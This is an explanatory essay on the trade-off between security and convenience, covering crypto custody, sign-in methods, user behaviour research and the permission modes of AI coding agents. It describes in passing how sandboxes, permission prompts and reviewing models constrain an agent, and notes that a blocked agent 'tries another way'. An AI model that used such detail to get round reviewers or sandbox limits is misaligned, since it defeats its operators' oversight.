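# Why users trade away security for convenience, and what that implies for safer AI deployment

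## What are the safer and the more convenient options being compared?

Usable security studies what people do with the protections software offers. A long-standing problem in the field is that people who know of a safer option often keep the more convenient one. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, such as running commands or sending messages. An agent can ask for the user's approval before each action or proceed without it. Proceeding without approval is faster.

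Two other versions of the choice have a longer record. People who own crypto-assets such as bitcoin can leave them with a company or secure them themselves. Anyone with an online account has to decide, or let the provider decide, how much proof of identity to give at sign-in.

### Who holds the key to a crypto-asset

A crypto-asset exists only as an entry in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together without a bank. The ledger records the balance at each address, and spending from an address requires its private key, a secret number that authorises the payment. *Not Your Keys, Not Your Coins* (Levitin, 2023) describes how a bitcoin payment works. The sender gets the recipient's address, writes a message assigning the coins to it, signs the message with the private key and broadcasts it to the network. Computers on the network check that the sender has not already spent the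 coins, then add the payment to the ledger.

The signature proves only possession of the key, so whoever has the key can spend the coins. In *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission compare the private key to a password that nobody can change or replace. A bank that suspects fraud can cancel a card and issue another, but an owner who suspects that someone has copied a private key can only move the coins to a new address before the thief takes them.

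People manage their keys with a wallet, which may be an app, a browser extension or a small device. Despite the name, it contains keys and no coins.

Under exchange custody, a company holds the private keys to a customer's crypto-assets. The company is usually an exchange, where people trade coins for ordinary money. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *I just have faith in my wallet to not mismanage my crypto*, liken the customer's view to that of an ordinary investment platform. The customer signs in with an email address and password and enters an amount and a destination, and the exchange's server signs the payment. A customer who forgets the password can reset it. The customer never handles a private key and may not have a separate address on the blockchain because, as Levitin points out, an exchange may pool many customers' coins in one wallet that it alone controls.

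Under self-custody, only the owner holds the private key. Wallet software creates the key on the owner's device and encrypts it with a password the owner picks. The password only unlocks that copy of the key, and no company can reset it. To send coins, the owner unlocks the wallet and the device signs the payment. The software also gives the owner a recovery phrase, a list of words that can be used to regenerate the key on a new device. Anyone who has the phrase controls the coins, because it works without the old device or the password. For more security, some owners keep the key on a hardware wallet, a device that stays off the internet. It costs money, they need it with them to make a payment, and they may still have to send their coins to an exchange to cash out.

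The two arrangements fail in different ways. With self-custody, an owner who breaks their phone can use the recovery phrase to restore the wallet on another. An owner who loses the phrase but still has a working wallet can move the coins to a new one. Losing both means losing the coins permanently, because nobody else has a copy of the phrase.

Customers who leave their coins with an exchange can lose access to them even if the keys remain intact. In Levitin's scenario, an exchange suffers losses from hacking or bad bets and secretly covers them with customers' coins. Word gets out, customers rush to withdraw, and the exchange files for bankruptcy. The best-known collapse, that of FTX in November 2022, followed the diversion of customers' money to a trading firm that the exchange's founder also controlled. In a bankruptcy, a court must decide who owns the coins. US law protects the customers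 of failed banks and stockbrokers, but Levitin found no such regime for crypto-assets and thought courts might well treat the coins as the exchange's property. Customers would then be unsecured creditors, close to last in line for whatever remained. Even if the court ruled that the coins were theirs, customers would wait a long time for access.

When the crypto lender Celsius went bankrupt, its terms of service determined who owned the coins customers had deposited. According to Croke Fairchild's *CLARITY in Bankruptcy* (2026), an article from a US law firm, the terms for Earn accounts gave Celsius title to the coins, so the court counted them among the company's assets. Customers with Custody accounts kept ownership of their coins. A bill pending in June 2026 would treat such coins as customer property whatever the terms say.

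The more convenient option is not always the less safe one. Exchange custody removes the risk that owners lose their own keys, but adds the risk that a company loses, steals or gambles away its customers' coins. Which risk is larger depends on the owner and the exchange. Someone who has already lost one recovery phrase may be safer with a well-run company. Research on exchange failures can hide this because it measures safety against one kind of danger. Liu and colleagues, for example, state that they leave the threats peculiar to self-custody out of their analysis. That limit is reasonable for a study of FTX, but "safer" there means "safer if the exchange fails".

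### Passwords, second proofs and passkeys

A crypto exchange account is no safer than its sign-in, so SEC staff advise strong passwords and more than one proof of identity for every online crypto account. Email and bank accounts have the same options.

When a login requires only a password, the service checks what the user types against its records, so anyone who learns the password can log in from anywhere. Thieves steal passwords from one site and try them on others, since people reuse them. They also use phishing, luring people to a fake page that records what they type.

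Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof besides the password, so a thief with only the password can't sign in. Most familiarly, the service texts a short code to the user's phone. But criminals have persuaded phone companies to move a victim's number onto their own SIM card, which lets them receive the codes. An authenticator app doesn't use the phone network to deliver codes. During set-up, the app and the service share a secret, usually through a QR code that the user scans. Each then uses that secret and the current time to compute the same short-lived code.

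Neither kind of code stops a phisher who acts quickly, because a user can type the code into a fake page and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one. Some apps ask the user to approve each login instead of entering a code. An attacker who already has the password can then send repeated requests until the user approves one out of weariness or habit. This is an example of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many similar prompts. It also matters a good deal for AI agents.

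A passkey is a sign-in credential that replaces the password and is stored on one device or synced between a person's devices. During setup, the device creates a pair of keys for that one service. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and gives the service the public key, which can only check them. At each later sign-in, the service sends a random number, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN, the device signs the number, and the service checks the signature. The user has no secret to type into a fake page, and the browser will use the passkey only at the web address it belongs to. An attacker who steals the service's database gets public keys, which cannot be used to sign in.

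Losing a passkey is also much less serious than losing a crypto key, because the service can check the person's identity some other way and register a new one. Attackers can also try this recovery process, so an account with a passkey is still weak if the process is careless. In daily use, a passkey can be quicker than a password plus a code. The inconvenience comes when setting it up, moving to a device from a different maker, or signing in on somebody else's computer.

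### One coding task under four settings

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a web application. The agent has to read the code, edit a file, run the project's tests and push (upload) the fix to the repository the developer's colleagues share. In many such projects, the command that runs the tests is `npm test`. It looks harmless and nearly always is, but it runs whatever the project's test scripts contain.

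The developer can have the agent show a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one action before the agent takes it, or confine the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. Under automated review, a model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. In bypass mode, the agent acts with no permission checks. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, offers all four. The table shows how the rules in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and its sandbox rules apply to each step of the task.

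| Step | Permission prompts | Sandbox, no prompts for confined commands | Automated review | Bypass mode |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Read the code | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a project file | User approves | User approves | Runs | Runs |
| Run `npm test` | User approves | Runs inside the sandbox | Runs if the reviewing model allows it | Runs |
| Push the fix | User approves | User approves the network address on first use | Runs if the reviewing model allows it | Runs |

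The prompt for the tests shows a short description, the command and a question about whether to proceed. The user can refuse or allow the command once. In Anthropic's example, the user can also allow it and stop being asked about `npm test` commands, or allow it and switch to automated review. The first of these two options saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same repository. Two of the four answers therefore reduce future prompts, and a user who starts in the most closely supervised setting can leave it with one keystroke.

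In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a command can do while it runs, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the command. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and little else. The limits have to cover both files and network access. As Anthropic explains, an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the developer's login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox. Even in a sound sandbox, a bad command can still wreck the work in the project folder.

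Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and on Windows it needs an extra Linux layer. It confines shell commands but not the agent's own file-editing tools, which is why the edit triggers a prompt. By contrast, OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes confinement as the default for the company's coding agent, Codex, which edits files and runs routine commands within the project folder without asking and seeks approval only to go beyond it.

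Automated review looks much like bypass mode to the user until the reviewing model blocks something. Then a notification appears, the agent receives the reason and tries another way, and after repeated blocks the approval prompts return. According to Anthropic, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal now start with automated review unless someone has chosen another setting. In Claude Code, the reviewing model can work with no sandbox around the agent, so a command it wrongly allows can do whatever the developer could do. In Codex, by contrast, the reviewing model reviews only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant."

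Claude Code users enter bypass mode by starting the program with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag or an equivalent setting. The first time, they must accept responsibility for the consequences in a dialog, which does not appear in later sessions once they have accepted. Claude Code then takes almost every action without asking for approval, though by default it still asks before trying to delete, for example, the whole home directory. Anthropic tells people to use the mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine.

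That advice shows that risk depends on what the agent can reach as well as whether it asks for approval. In bypass mode the agent doesn't ask, but it can reach little of value in a throwaway container, whereas on a laptop full of passwords and client data it can reach all of them. Codex's equivalent of the laptop case, which OpenAI calls full access, turns off both the sandbox and the approvals.

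### Friction cost and tolerated risk

Friction cost is the time, effort, money and lost capability that a safer option imposes on its user. Tolerated risk is the expected loss a person accepts by staying with the more convenient option, calculated by multiplying the probability of each thing that could go wrong by the damage it would do, then adding up the results. Friction cost comes from the option the person turned down and tolerated risk from the one they kept, but people confuse them because both seem to show how much someone cares about security.

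In an invented example, a person has $5,000 of bitcoin on an exchange, with a 1 in 100 chance each year that the exchange fails and the whole sum disappears. The tolerated risk is an expected loss of $50 a year. The friction of self-custody is the price of a hardware wallet, an afternoon of set-up and a few extra minutes with every payment. A cheaper, simpler device would reduce only the friction, while a better-run exchange would reduce only the tolerated risk. If the person also had a 1 in 50 chance each year of losing both the wallet and the recovery phrase, self-custody would carry an expected loss of $100 a year, and moving the coins would leave them worse off even before counting the friction.

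We can't tell from a choice alone how risky someone thinks the convenient option is or how burdensome they find the safer one. Someone who keeps their cryptocurrency on an exchange may think the risk is close to zero, or may think it is high but find self-custody unbearable. They may also never have thought about it. Levitin argues that customers can't readily judge how likely an exchange is to go bankrupt or how that would affect them, and so probably ignore the risk. "Tolerated" here means that the person bears the risk, whether or not they ever weighed it.

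With AI agents, friction and risk can at least be measured. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* measures the friction that remains under automated review by counting the harmless actions that the reviewing model blocks, and the remaining risk by counting the dangerous actions that it lets through. A stricter reviewing model generally blocks more harmless actions and lets through fewer dangerous ones.

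Frequent permission prompts can also weaken the protection they are meant to provide. OpenAI complains of the friction they cause, since a team of agents loses productivity when it halts every few minutes for permission. Anthropic adds that users who face many prompts in a row stop paying close attention to what they approve. A developer who has stopped paying attention is still interrupted by every prompt, but has a tolerated risk close to that of a colleague in bypass mode.

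## Why would a reasonable person choose the less secure option?

Someone who approves an AI agent's requests without reading them, or leaves coins on an exchange, may be making a mistake, or may have weighed the options and decided correctly. Researchers have proposed five explanations for such choices. The safer option's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. People may have used up the effort they are willing to put into security. They may have seen so many warnings that they no longer notice them. They may be wrong about how large the risk is or who bears it. Or they may stay with whatever they already have, which is known as status quo bias.

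Several of these reasons can apply to the same person, and they call for different remedies. Telling investors about exchange failures won't help if they already know the odds and find a hardware wallet too much trouble.

### When safety costs more than it saves

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people are usually rational to ignore security advice, though security professionals have often blamed laziness or ignorance. Following advice takes everyone a little effort every day, while an attack harms only a few people, usually once. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per user a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

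Herley compared the time users lose to phishing with the time it takes to avoid it, using an estimate that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year. At ten hours per victim, the average user loses 2.2 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for signs of a fake, at a minute a day, takes 365 minutes. The financial losses do little more to justify the checking. Herley put US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult, and banks were refunding nearly all of it. US rules also capped a customer's liability for most unauthorised transfers at $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days of discovering it, even if they had written the PIN on the card.

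The externalities in Herley's title are costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. When a phishing attack succeeds, the victim spends hours on the phone to their bank, not the phisher. Similarly, users spend the time it takes to follow security advice, so the people who write it tend to treat that time as free. Valued at twice the minimum wage, an hour from every online adult in the US was worth $2.6 billion. Herley also complained that advice-givers describe the worst case, while users respond to the average one. With a victimisation rate of 0.37%, the worst case is about 270 times as bad as the average.

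Herley's arithmetic is hard to fault, but an average for all users is a poor guide to the risk for someone with an unusually valuable account. Losses are also low partly because some people do take precautions, and attackers might try harder if everyone stopped. The argument is weakest where Herley treats users' rejection of advice as evidence that following it isn't worth the effort, since people who had never thought about the matter would ignore the advice too.

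### A break-even rule

Herley's test for a piece of advice is that its cost must be smaller than the harm of an attack multiplied by the reduction in the chance of suffering it. One more term, for the share of the loss that falls on the user, turns this into a rule for one person choosing between two options. Switch to the safer option when

(p − q) × L × s > c

Here p and q are the yearly chances of loss under the convenient and safer options, L is the amount at stake, s is the share of the loss the user bears, and c is the yearly friction cost. The left side is the expected saving from switching.

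Two people with coins on an exchange are considering a hardware wallet. In this illustrative example, the exchange has a 2% chance each year of losing everything, and each owner has a 0.5% chance each year of losing the coins in self-custody. The wallet costs $80 and lasts four years, which comes to $20 a year. Looking after it takes two hours a year, which each owner values at $20 an hour, so the friction cost is $60 a year. The table applies the rule with q at 0.5% throughout.

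| Case | L | p | s | Expected yearly saving | Cheaper choice at c = $60 |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | :--- |
| Small holding | $800 | 2% | 1 | $12 | Stay on the exchange |
| Large holding | $50,000 | 2% | 1 | $750 | Switch |
| Large holding, others bear 95% of the loss | $50,000 | 2% | 0.05 | $37.50 | Stay on the exchange |
| Large holding, owner thinks p is 0.6% | $50,000 | 0.6% | 1 | $50 | Stay, by mistake |
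| Small holding, owner thinks p is 10% | $800 | 10% | 1 | $76 | Switch, by mistake |

With these values, the two options break even at $4,000. Someone with $800 in coins is right to leave them where they are, but someone with $50,000 loses about $690 a year in expectation by doing so.

A small s reverses the answer for the large holding. If a refund scheme covered 95% of losses, the same owner would have no reason to bother with the safer option, and most of any loss would fall on whoever funds the scheme. When a developer runs an agent in bypass mode on a laptop full of client data, the loss falls largely on the clients. A choice can therefore be reasonable for the user but bad overall, which gives whoever bears the loss a motive to require the safer option or make it easier.

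Using a single value of s works for sign-in, because a bank refunds the same theft however the customer logs in. It makes self-custody look better than it is, because no scheme refunds an owner who loses a recovery phrase. If the scheme covers only exchange losses, the owner of $50,000 expects to lose $50 a year on the exchange and $250 a year in self-custody, so moving the coins would be a bad deal even if it took no effort.

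A wrong estimate of p can make people too reluctant or too eager to switch. The fourth owner in the table doesn't switch because an exchange failure seems a third as likely as it is, and the fifth spends $60 to save $12. The rule also assumes that people care only about the expected loss. Someone whose life savings are at stake may reasonably pay more than that to avoid ruin, as insurance buyers do, so the rule probably understates the case for switching when holdings are large.

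### Do people weigh costs and risks this way?

In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018), Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson tested something close to this rule with real money. They gave 150 online workers a mock bank account that could pay out up to $5. Participants had to log in daily for five days to earn the money or keep it. At sign-up, the researchers told each participant the chance that a script would "hack" the account and empty it (1%, 20% or 50%) and the share of hacks that 2FA would prevent (50% or 90%). Those who chose 2FA had to type in a texted code at every login. Five days after the first game ended, the researchers ran it again with newly drawn odds.

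In the first round, 51% of participants turned on 2FA. The researchers valued participants' time at $4.97 an hour and used that to work out whether 2FA was worth it for each person. By that measure, 48% chose correctly in the first round and 58% in the second. The researchers interpret this as bounded rationality, meaning that people take some of the costs and risks into account but not all. But there were only two options, so choosing at random would have done about as well as participants did in the first round.

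The details give better evidence that people weighed their options. In the highest-risk games, 63% chose correctly in the first round and 75% in the second. People who had been slow to log in during the first round were a little less likely to choose 2FA in the second, which suggests that they had learned how much time it would take them. But people who started with $5 and could lose it had 2.3 times higher odds of turning on 2FA than people who earned the money day by day, although the amount at stake was the same.

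In the lowest-risk games, 2FA saved less than five cents in expectation and was never worth the time, yet only 33% of participants made the correct choice in the first round, which was to leave it off. The other two-thirds took a precaution that wasn't worth the time, the opposite of what you would expect from Herley's account. The figure deserves some caution because it is hard to reconcile with the study's regression, in which a higher stated risk made people more likely to turn on 2FA.

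Redmiles and colleagues also calculated when 2FA would be worth using for workers on the real platform, assuming that it stops half of all attacks. A worker with $741 in the account who logs in every day would break even if the yearly chance of a hack were 4.9%. For one who logs in once a week, the break-even chance is only 1.5%, because they spend less time typing codes. For daily users who keep very little money there, it is 68%. Under assumptions about risk that the researchers admit are arbitrary, making everyone use 2FA would produce a net loss of $126 per 1,000 workers, while having only those who benefit use it would produce a net gain of $96. Herley's argument may therefore hold for the average user but not for a sizeable minority.

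The break-even rule also treats p and L as independent, and they probably aren't. Redmiles and colleagues cite an experiment by Rounds and others in which attacks on an account increased with its value and decreased with its security. If thieves go after large accounts, the expected benefit of switching grows faster than the balance.

### Limits on effort and attention

The rule covers one decision at a time, but people face dozens of security demands. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves, and Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a threshold and then comply less. So c for any one precaution depends on how much an employer or a website has already asked for, and an employee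 might refuse a worthwhile request only because it came after too many others.

Herley used the same idea. The US government's list of security tips for ordinary users had 51 entries, each linked to at least a page of text. The typical person had 25 password-protected accounts and about six or seven passwords, so following the rule against reusing passwords meant remembering almost four times as many. A larger set of interviews, reported in *Comply or die is dead*, covers 126 employees' reasons for breaking security policies. A prominent reason was the conflict they saw between security and productive work.

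Interviews are good at showing what people find burdensome, but they can't show how much burden people will accept before they stop complying. After any refusal, it is therefore easy to say that the budget must have run out. Testing that explanation requires removing one demand and checking whether compliance with the others improves.

People can also stop responding to warnings without deciding to, through habituation, a decline in response to a repeated stimulus. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used fMRI scans and found that activity in visual-processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned 15 people daily for a working week while showing them security warnings among other images, and tracked their eye movements. Attention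 fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight, but still declined over the week.

Their second experiment measured behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and rated three apps each weekday on their own phones, from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed what the app wanted permission to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules. The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day. The share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55% among those whose warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

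Ignorance can't explain this result, because everybody knew which permissions to refuse. Both groups had the same experience of harmless apps, so the 21-percentage-point difference made by changing the look of the warning is good evidence of habituation. The 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings could be habituation, or it could be what a follower of Herley might suggest, that the students had correctly learned the apps did them no harm. An AI agent can easily ask for more approvals in an hour than these students saw in a day.

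### Wrong beliefs about the risk

People can also apply the rule sensibly but misjudge p, the chance of a loss, or s, their own share of it. Mistakes about s seem especially likely when a new service looks like a familiar one. Bank customers are used to refunds, and an exchange account has a similar login page and balance, but US law gives exchange customers no comparable protection if the company fails. Someone with $50,000 who assumes bank-like protection is in effect setting s to 0.05 instead of 1, and so calculates a saving of $37.50 instead of $750.

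If this explanation is right, accurate information should change what people do. One experiment applied this idea by informing investors about decentralised exchanges, where people trade without handing over their keys. But information can't be the whole answer, because when Redmiles and colleagues told participants the exact odds, about half still chose wrongly.

The same researchers looked for signs that people misjudge risks they create themselves. They expected people's choice of password to be related to their choice of 2FA, for instance because someone with a weak password has more to gain from 2FA. They found no relationship and suggested that people may not realise how a weak password adds to their risk. The experiment can't support much of a conclusion here, because a random draw decided who got hacked and the researchers had told participants so. Even a participant who understood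 the game perfectly would have had no reason to consider password strength when choosing 2FA.

### Inertia and the power of defaults

In the 2FA experiment, the best predictor of people's choice in the second round was their choice in the first. People who had turned on 2FA in the first round had 83 times the odds of turning it on in the second as people who had not, even though the researchers had drawn new risks for everyone. Inertia may explain part of this, but so may stable preferences, since someone who hates typing in codes will hate it in both rounds. To isolate inertia, researchers have to assign the starting point themselves, as experiments on defaults do by varying which option takes effect if a person does nothing.

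Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 comparisons between people who had an option unless they declined it and people who had to ask for it, with 73,675 participants in total. Making the option the default increased uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for behavioural research. Where the choice was yes or no, the average increase was 27 percentage points. The results varied widely, with 46 comparisons showing a clear increase, ten showing no clear effect and two showing a decrease.

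Inertia is only one reason people keep defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues distinguish three ways a default can work: people may take it as a recommendation, feel that they already have the option and be reluctant to give it up, or want to avoid the effort of changing it. Defaults had more effect when they worked in the first two ways. Someone who accepts a software maker's default because the maker presumably knows best is acting on information, even if that information is poor.

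The size of such effects came into dispute in 2022. A meta-analysis by Mertens and others had put the average effect of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open, at 0.43 standard deviations. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for this and got 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also disagreed with Mertens's estimate, and Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives their corrected average as −0.01.

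Defaults fare better than most nudges after the correction. They belong to a category that Maier and colleagues call "structure", where the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43. The evidence was inconclusive about whether these nudges have an effect. For nudges that work through information, the corrected estimate was zero, with strong evidence of no average effect. The same team later wrote, in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, that they should have called their paper "No Overall Evidence", because some nudges may well work. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to the averages because they mix interventions that have little in common.

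More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses with an average effect of 0.27, which falls to almost nothing after a correction for small studies' tendency to report large effects. The researchers behind the synthesis warn that such corrections can be too large. The article also notes that trials by two government nudge units moved behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 for trials published in academic journals.

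For defaults in particular, Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that weak results were missing, though they caution that one of their tests is unreliable when studies differ so much. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect at 0.58, but from only 14 observations and with a range of 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults very probably change choices, but the 27-point average is a poor forecast for any new setting. Time to think may also matter a good deal. In the experiments behind *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults had an advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer.

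### Telling the explanations apart

All five explanations fit the bare fact that someone kept the convenient option. They differ in what should make that person switch.

| Explanation | People should switch when | Little should change when |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Rational rejection | The stakes rise or the safer option gets cheaper | Someone repeats advice they already know |
| Limited effort | Someone removes unrelated security chores | Someone adds another request, however sensible |
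| Habituation | Warnings become rarer or look different | The same warning appears more often |
| Wrong beliefs | They learn the true odds, or who bears the loss | Someone tells them what they already believe |
| Inertia | The safer option becomes the default | The stakes rise but nothing forces a new decision |

Switching when the stakes rise doesn't prove that people had already weighed the risk, because higher stakes may lead them to look it up for the first time. People who switch after reading about an exchange collapse may have corrected a belief, or the news may have prompted a decision they had been putting off. One way to separate these explanations is to send some customers a plain reminder to review their settings and others the same reminder with the true odds. Only the difference in switching between the groups can be attributed to beliefs.

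Changing a default is the hardest test to interpret because it usually removes the effort of setting up the safer option as well as changing the starting point, so uptake would also rise under rational rejection. Looking at who switches back helps separate rational rejection from inertia. If people are weighing effort against risk, those with little at stake should return to the convenient option and those with a lot should stay. Under pure inertia, hardly anyone would return, whatever the stakes. This comparison works only if the safer option takes continuing effort, as typing in codes or answering permission prompts does. A hardware wallet takes most of its effort at the start, so even someone with $800 to protect might sensibly keep using one that somebody else had set up.

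## How much do people lose on exchanges, and how much in self-custody?

To apply the break-even rule to crypto, an owner needs the yearly chances of losing coins on an exchange and in self-custody. The 2% and 0.5% in the earlier example were invented. Analysts estimate how much thieves take, but customers lose coins in an exchange theft only if the exchange fails to replace them.

### Mt. Gox, FTX and Bybit

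Around 850,000 bitcoins disappeared from the exchange Mt. Gox in 2014. Liu and colleagues value the stolen coins at about $480 million. *Comparison of Cryptocurrency Storage Methods* (Ludvig and Župan, 2026) uses the case to illustrate the misuse of hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet. Exchanges keep some coins in hot wallets so that they can pay withdrawals quickly. Keeping the keys offline is safer but slower, so exchanges, like their customers, have to choose between security and convenience.

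The exchange FTX diverted $8.9 billion of its customers' money to its founder's trading firm, Alameda Research, according to Liu and colleagues. FTX opened in 2019, and by 2022 it had more than five million users and a valuation of $32 billion. When it collapsed that November, many users could not recover their funds. A US court later sentenced the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison. Protecting the private keys better against hackers would not have helped FTX's customers, because the people who took the money already controlled the keys.

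Outside thieves stole coins from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Garcia's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (2025) puts the loss at $1.4 billion, while The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025) puts it at $1.5 billion. Ludvig and Župan trace the theft to weaknesses in the exchange's internal transfers. The FBI quickly blamed North Korea. Bybit covered its customers' losses.

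### The Binance theft of 2026

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest crypto exchange. According to the company's account, summarised in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an employee on the team that builds Binance's wallets downloaded a software tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the login details, but by then the hackers knew who worked on the wallets.

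In September, a second engineer looking for a new job interviewed with a fake company. Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026) reports that the supposed chief executive asked the engineer to download an assignment containing malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they began moving coins out.

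The thieves took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five hot wallets in four minutes. Binance suspended withdrawals, but that alone couldn't stop them, and coins were still leaving nearly four hours after the first transfer. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, though North Korea denies this. Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats that year.

Binance (2026) stated on 31 October that it had set aside more than $6.34 billion of company money and had covered 90% of the loss. The money came from its corporate treasury, an emergency fund for users and part of an insurance fund for its futures business. By then it had fully replaced bitcoin and nine other major coins, but the rest were harder to buy in bulk. *Binance co-CEO says customers won't lose a dime after massive $6B heist* (Altus, 2026) put the replaced share at 98% on 3 November. *Binance completó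 la reposición de los fondos robados* (iProUP, 2026) reported that the company had replaced everything by 12 November.

Binance customers couldn't withdraw funds for about two days, while the price of bitcoin fell more than 4%. When withdrawals reopened, customers took out a net $4.7 billion, Lacsina reports in *After a $6.3 billion hack, Binance's emergency fund is only half full*. Binance didn't finish work on its withdrawal systems until 26 November.

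A month before the Binance theft, thieves also robbed the exchange Bitget. The Hacker News' *Bitget Says Suspected North Korean Hackers Stole $351.6M After Backend Compromise* (2026) describes how they got into a wallet system and faked transaction data. The estimated loss later rose to $387.5 million. Mascellino's *Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach* (2026) reports that bitcoin withdrawals had resumed by 28 September.

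### Why some customers got everything back

An exchange can absorb a theft if it has enough money of its own. Suppose it owes customers D, holds coins worth D, and has a further E of its own money. If thieves take T, and T is at most E, the exchange can still pay everyone. If T is larger, D + E − T is left, and sharing it in proportion to balances gives each customer (D + E − T) / D of what they are owed.

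If an exchange holds the $10 billion it owes customers plus $2 billion of its own, it can still repay everyone in full after a $1.5 billion theft. After a $4 billion theft it has $8 billion left, or 80 cents for each dollar it owes if customers share the loss equally. In a rush to withdraw, though, the first customers out get all their money until the $8 billion is gone, and the rest get nothing, which is why a struggling exchange freezes withdrawals.

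Bybit and FTX differed mainly in whether they could cover their losses. Bybit could replace what thieves took, but FTX couldn't replace what it had diverted, so its customers had to wait for the bankruptcy court. A well-funded exchange can survive a very large theft, and bad management can make an exchange fail even if outsiders steal nothing.

Binance's customers got their coins back because the company could afford it, but it is less clear whether it could do so again. Lacsina reports that Binance's emergency fund for users now holds $500 million, half its pre-attack target, and that the company has given no date for refilling it. Law enforcement agencies and the issuers of dollar-linked coins have frozen between $2.7 billion and $3 billion of the stolen money, but none of it has gone back to Binance yet.

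Customers can't easily see how large E is. Some exchanges, including Binance, publish a "proof of reserves", which uses cryptography to show that the exchange holds enough coins to cover its customers' balances. Liu and colleagues point out that such proofs often leave out what the exchange owes, are open to manipulation and depend on the honesty of outside auditors. An exchange could hold every customer's coins on the day of the proof and still owe a lender more than it could repay.

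### Repayment in dollars or in coins

Binance bought back the missing coins, so a customer who had one bitcoin before the theft still had one afterwards. But when an exchange goes bankrupt, US bankruptcy law generally converts each customer's claim into dollars at the coin's price on the day the company files. The customer may then wait years to be paid, and the claim doesn't change with the coin's price.

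In this invented example, a customer has one bitcoin on an exchange that files for bankruptcy when the price is $20,000, and the court eventually pays the claim in full.

| Bitcoin price on the day of payment | Customer receives | Bitcoin that buys |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | 1 |
| $60,000 | $20,000 | 0.33 |

If the estate had money to spare and paid 120% of each claim, a customer with a $20,000 claim would get $24,000. The estate could truthfully say that the customer had received more than they were owed, but at $60,000 a coin the money would buy back only 0.4 of a bitcoin. A fixed claim is better than the coins if the price falls, but people who bought bitcoin presumably wanted to benefit if it rose.

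The date used to value lost coins matters a great deal because bitcoin's price has changed so much. The two estimates for Mt. Gox imply a price of about $565 per bitcoin. At the 3 November 2026 price of $77,400, the same 850,000 coins would have been worth about $66 billion, and a customer repaid $565 for each lost coin could have bought back less than 1% of it. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a claim fixed at that month's price would have gained nothing when bitcoin passed $100,000 in late 2024.

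Any ranking of exchange failures has the same problem. Mt. Gox is the smallest of the four big cases at the prices of the time, but by far the largest at today's coin prices.

### Thefts from personal wallets

Chainalysis, a firm that traces payments on blockchains, counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025, which took $713 million from at least 80,000 victims. That averages about $4,500 per theft and at most about $8,900 per victim. The number of thefts had roughly tripled since 2022, but losses were less than half the $1.5 billion stolen in 2024. The Block interprets this as attackers stealing smaller amounts from more people.

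Chainalysis also reports that personal wallets accounted for 7.3% of all stolen crypto in 2022 and 44% in 2024. The 2025 share can be calculated from the totals and depends heavily on whether the Bybit theft is included.

| Period | Taken from personal wallets | All thefts | Personal-wallet share |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 2024 | $1.5 billion | $3.38 billion | 44% |
| 2025 | $713 million | $3.41 billion | 21% |
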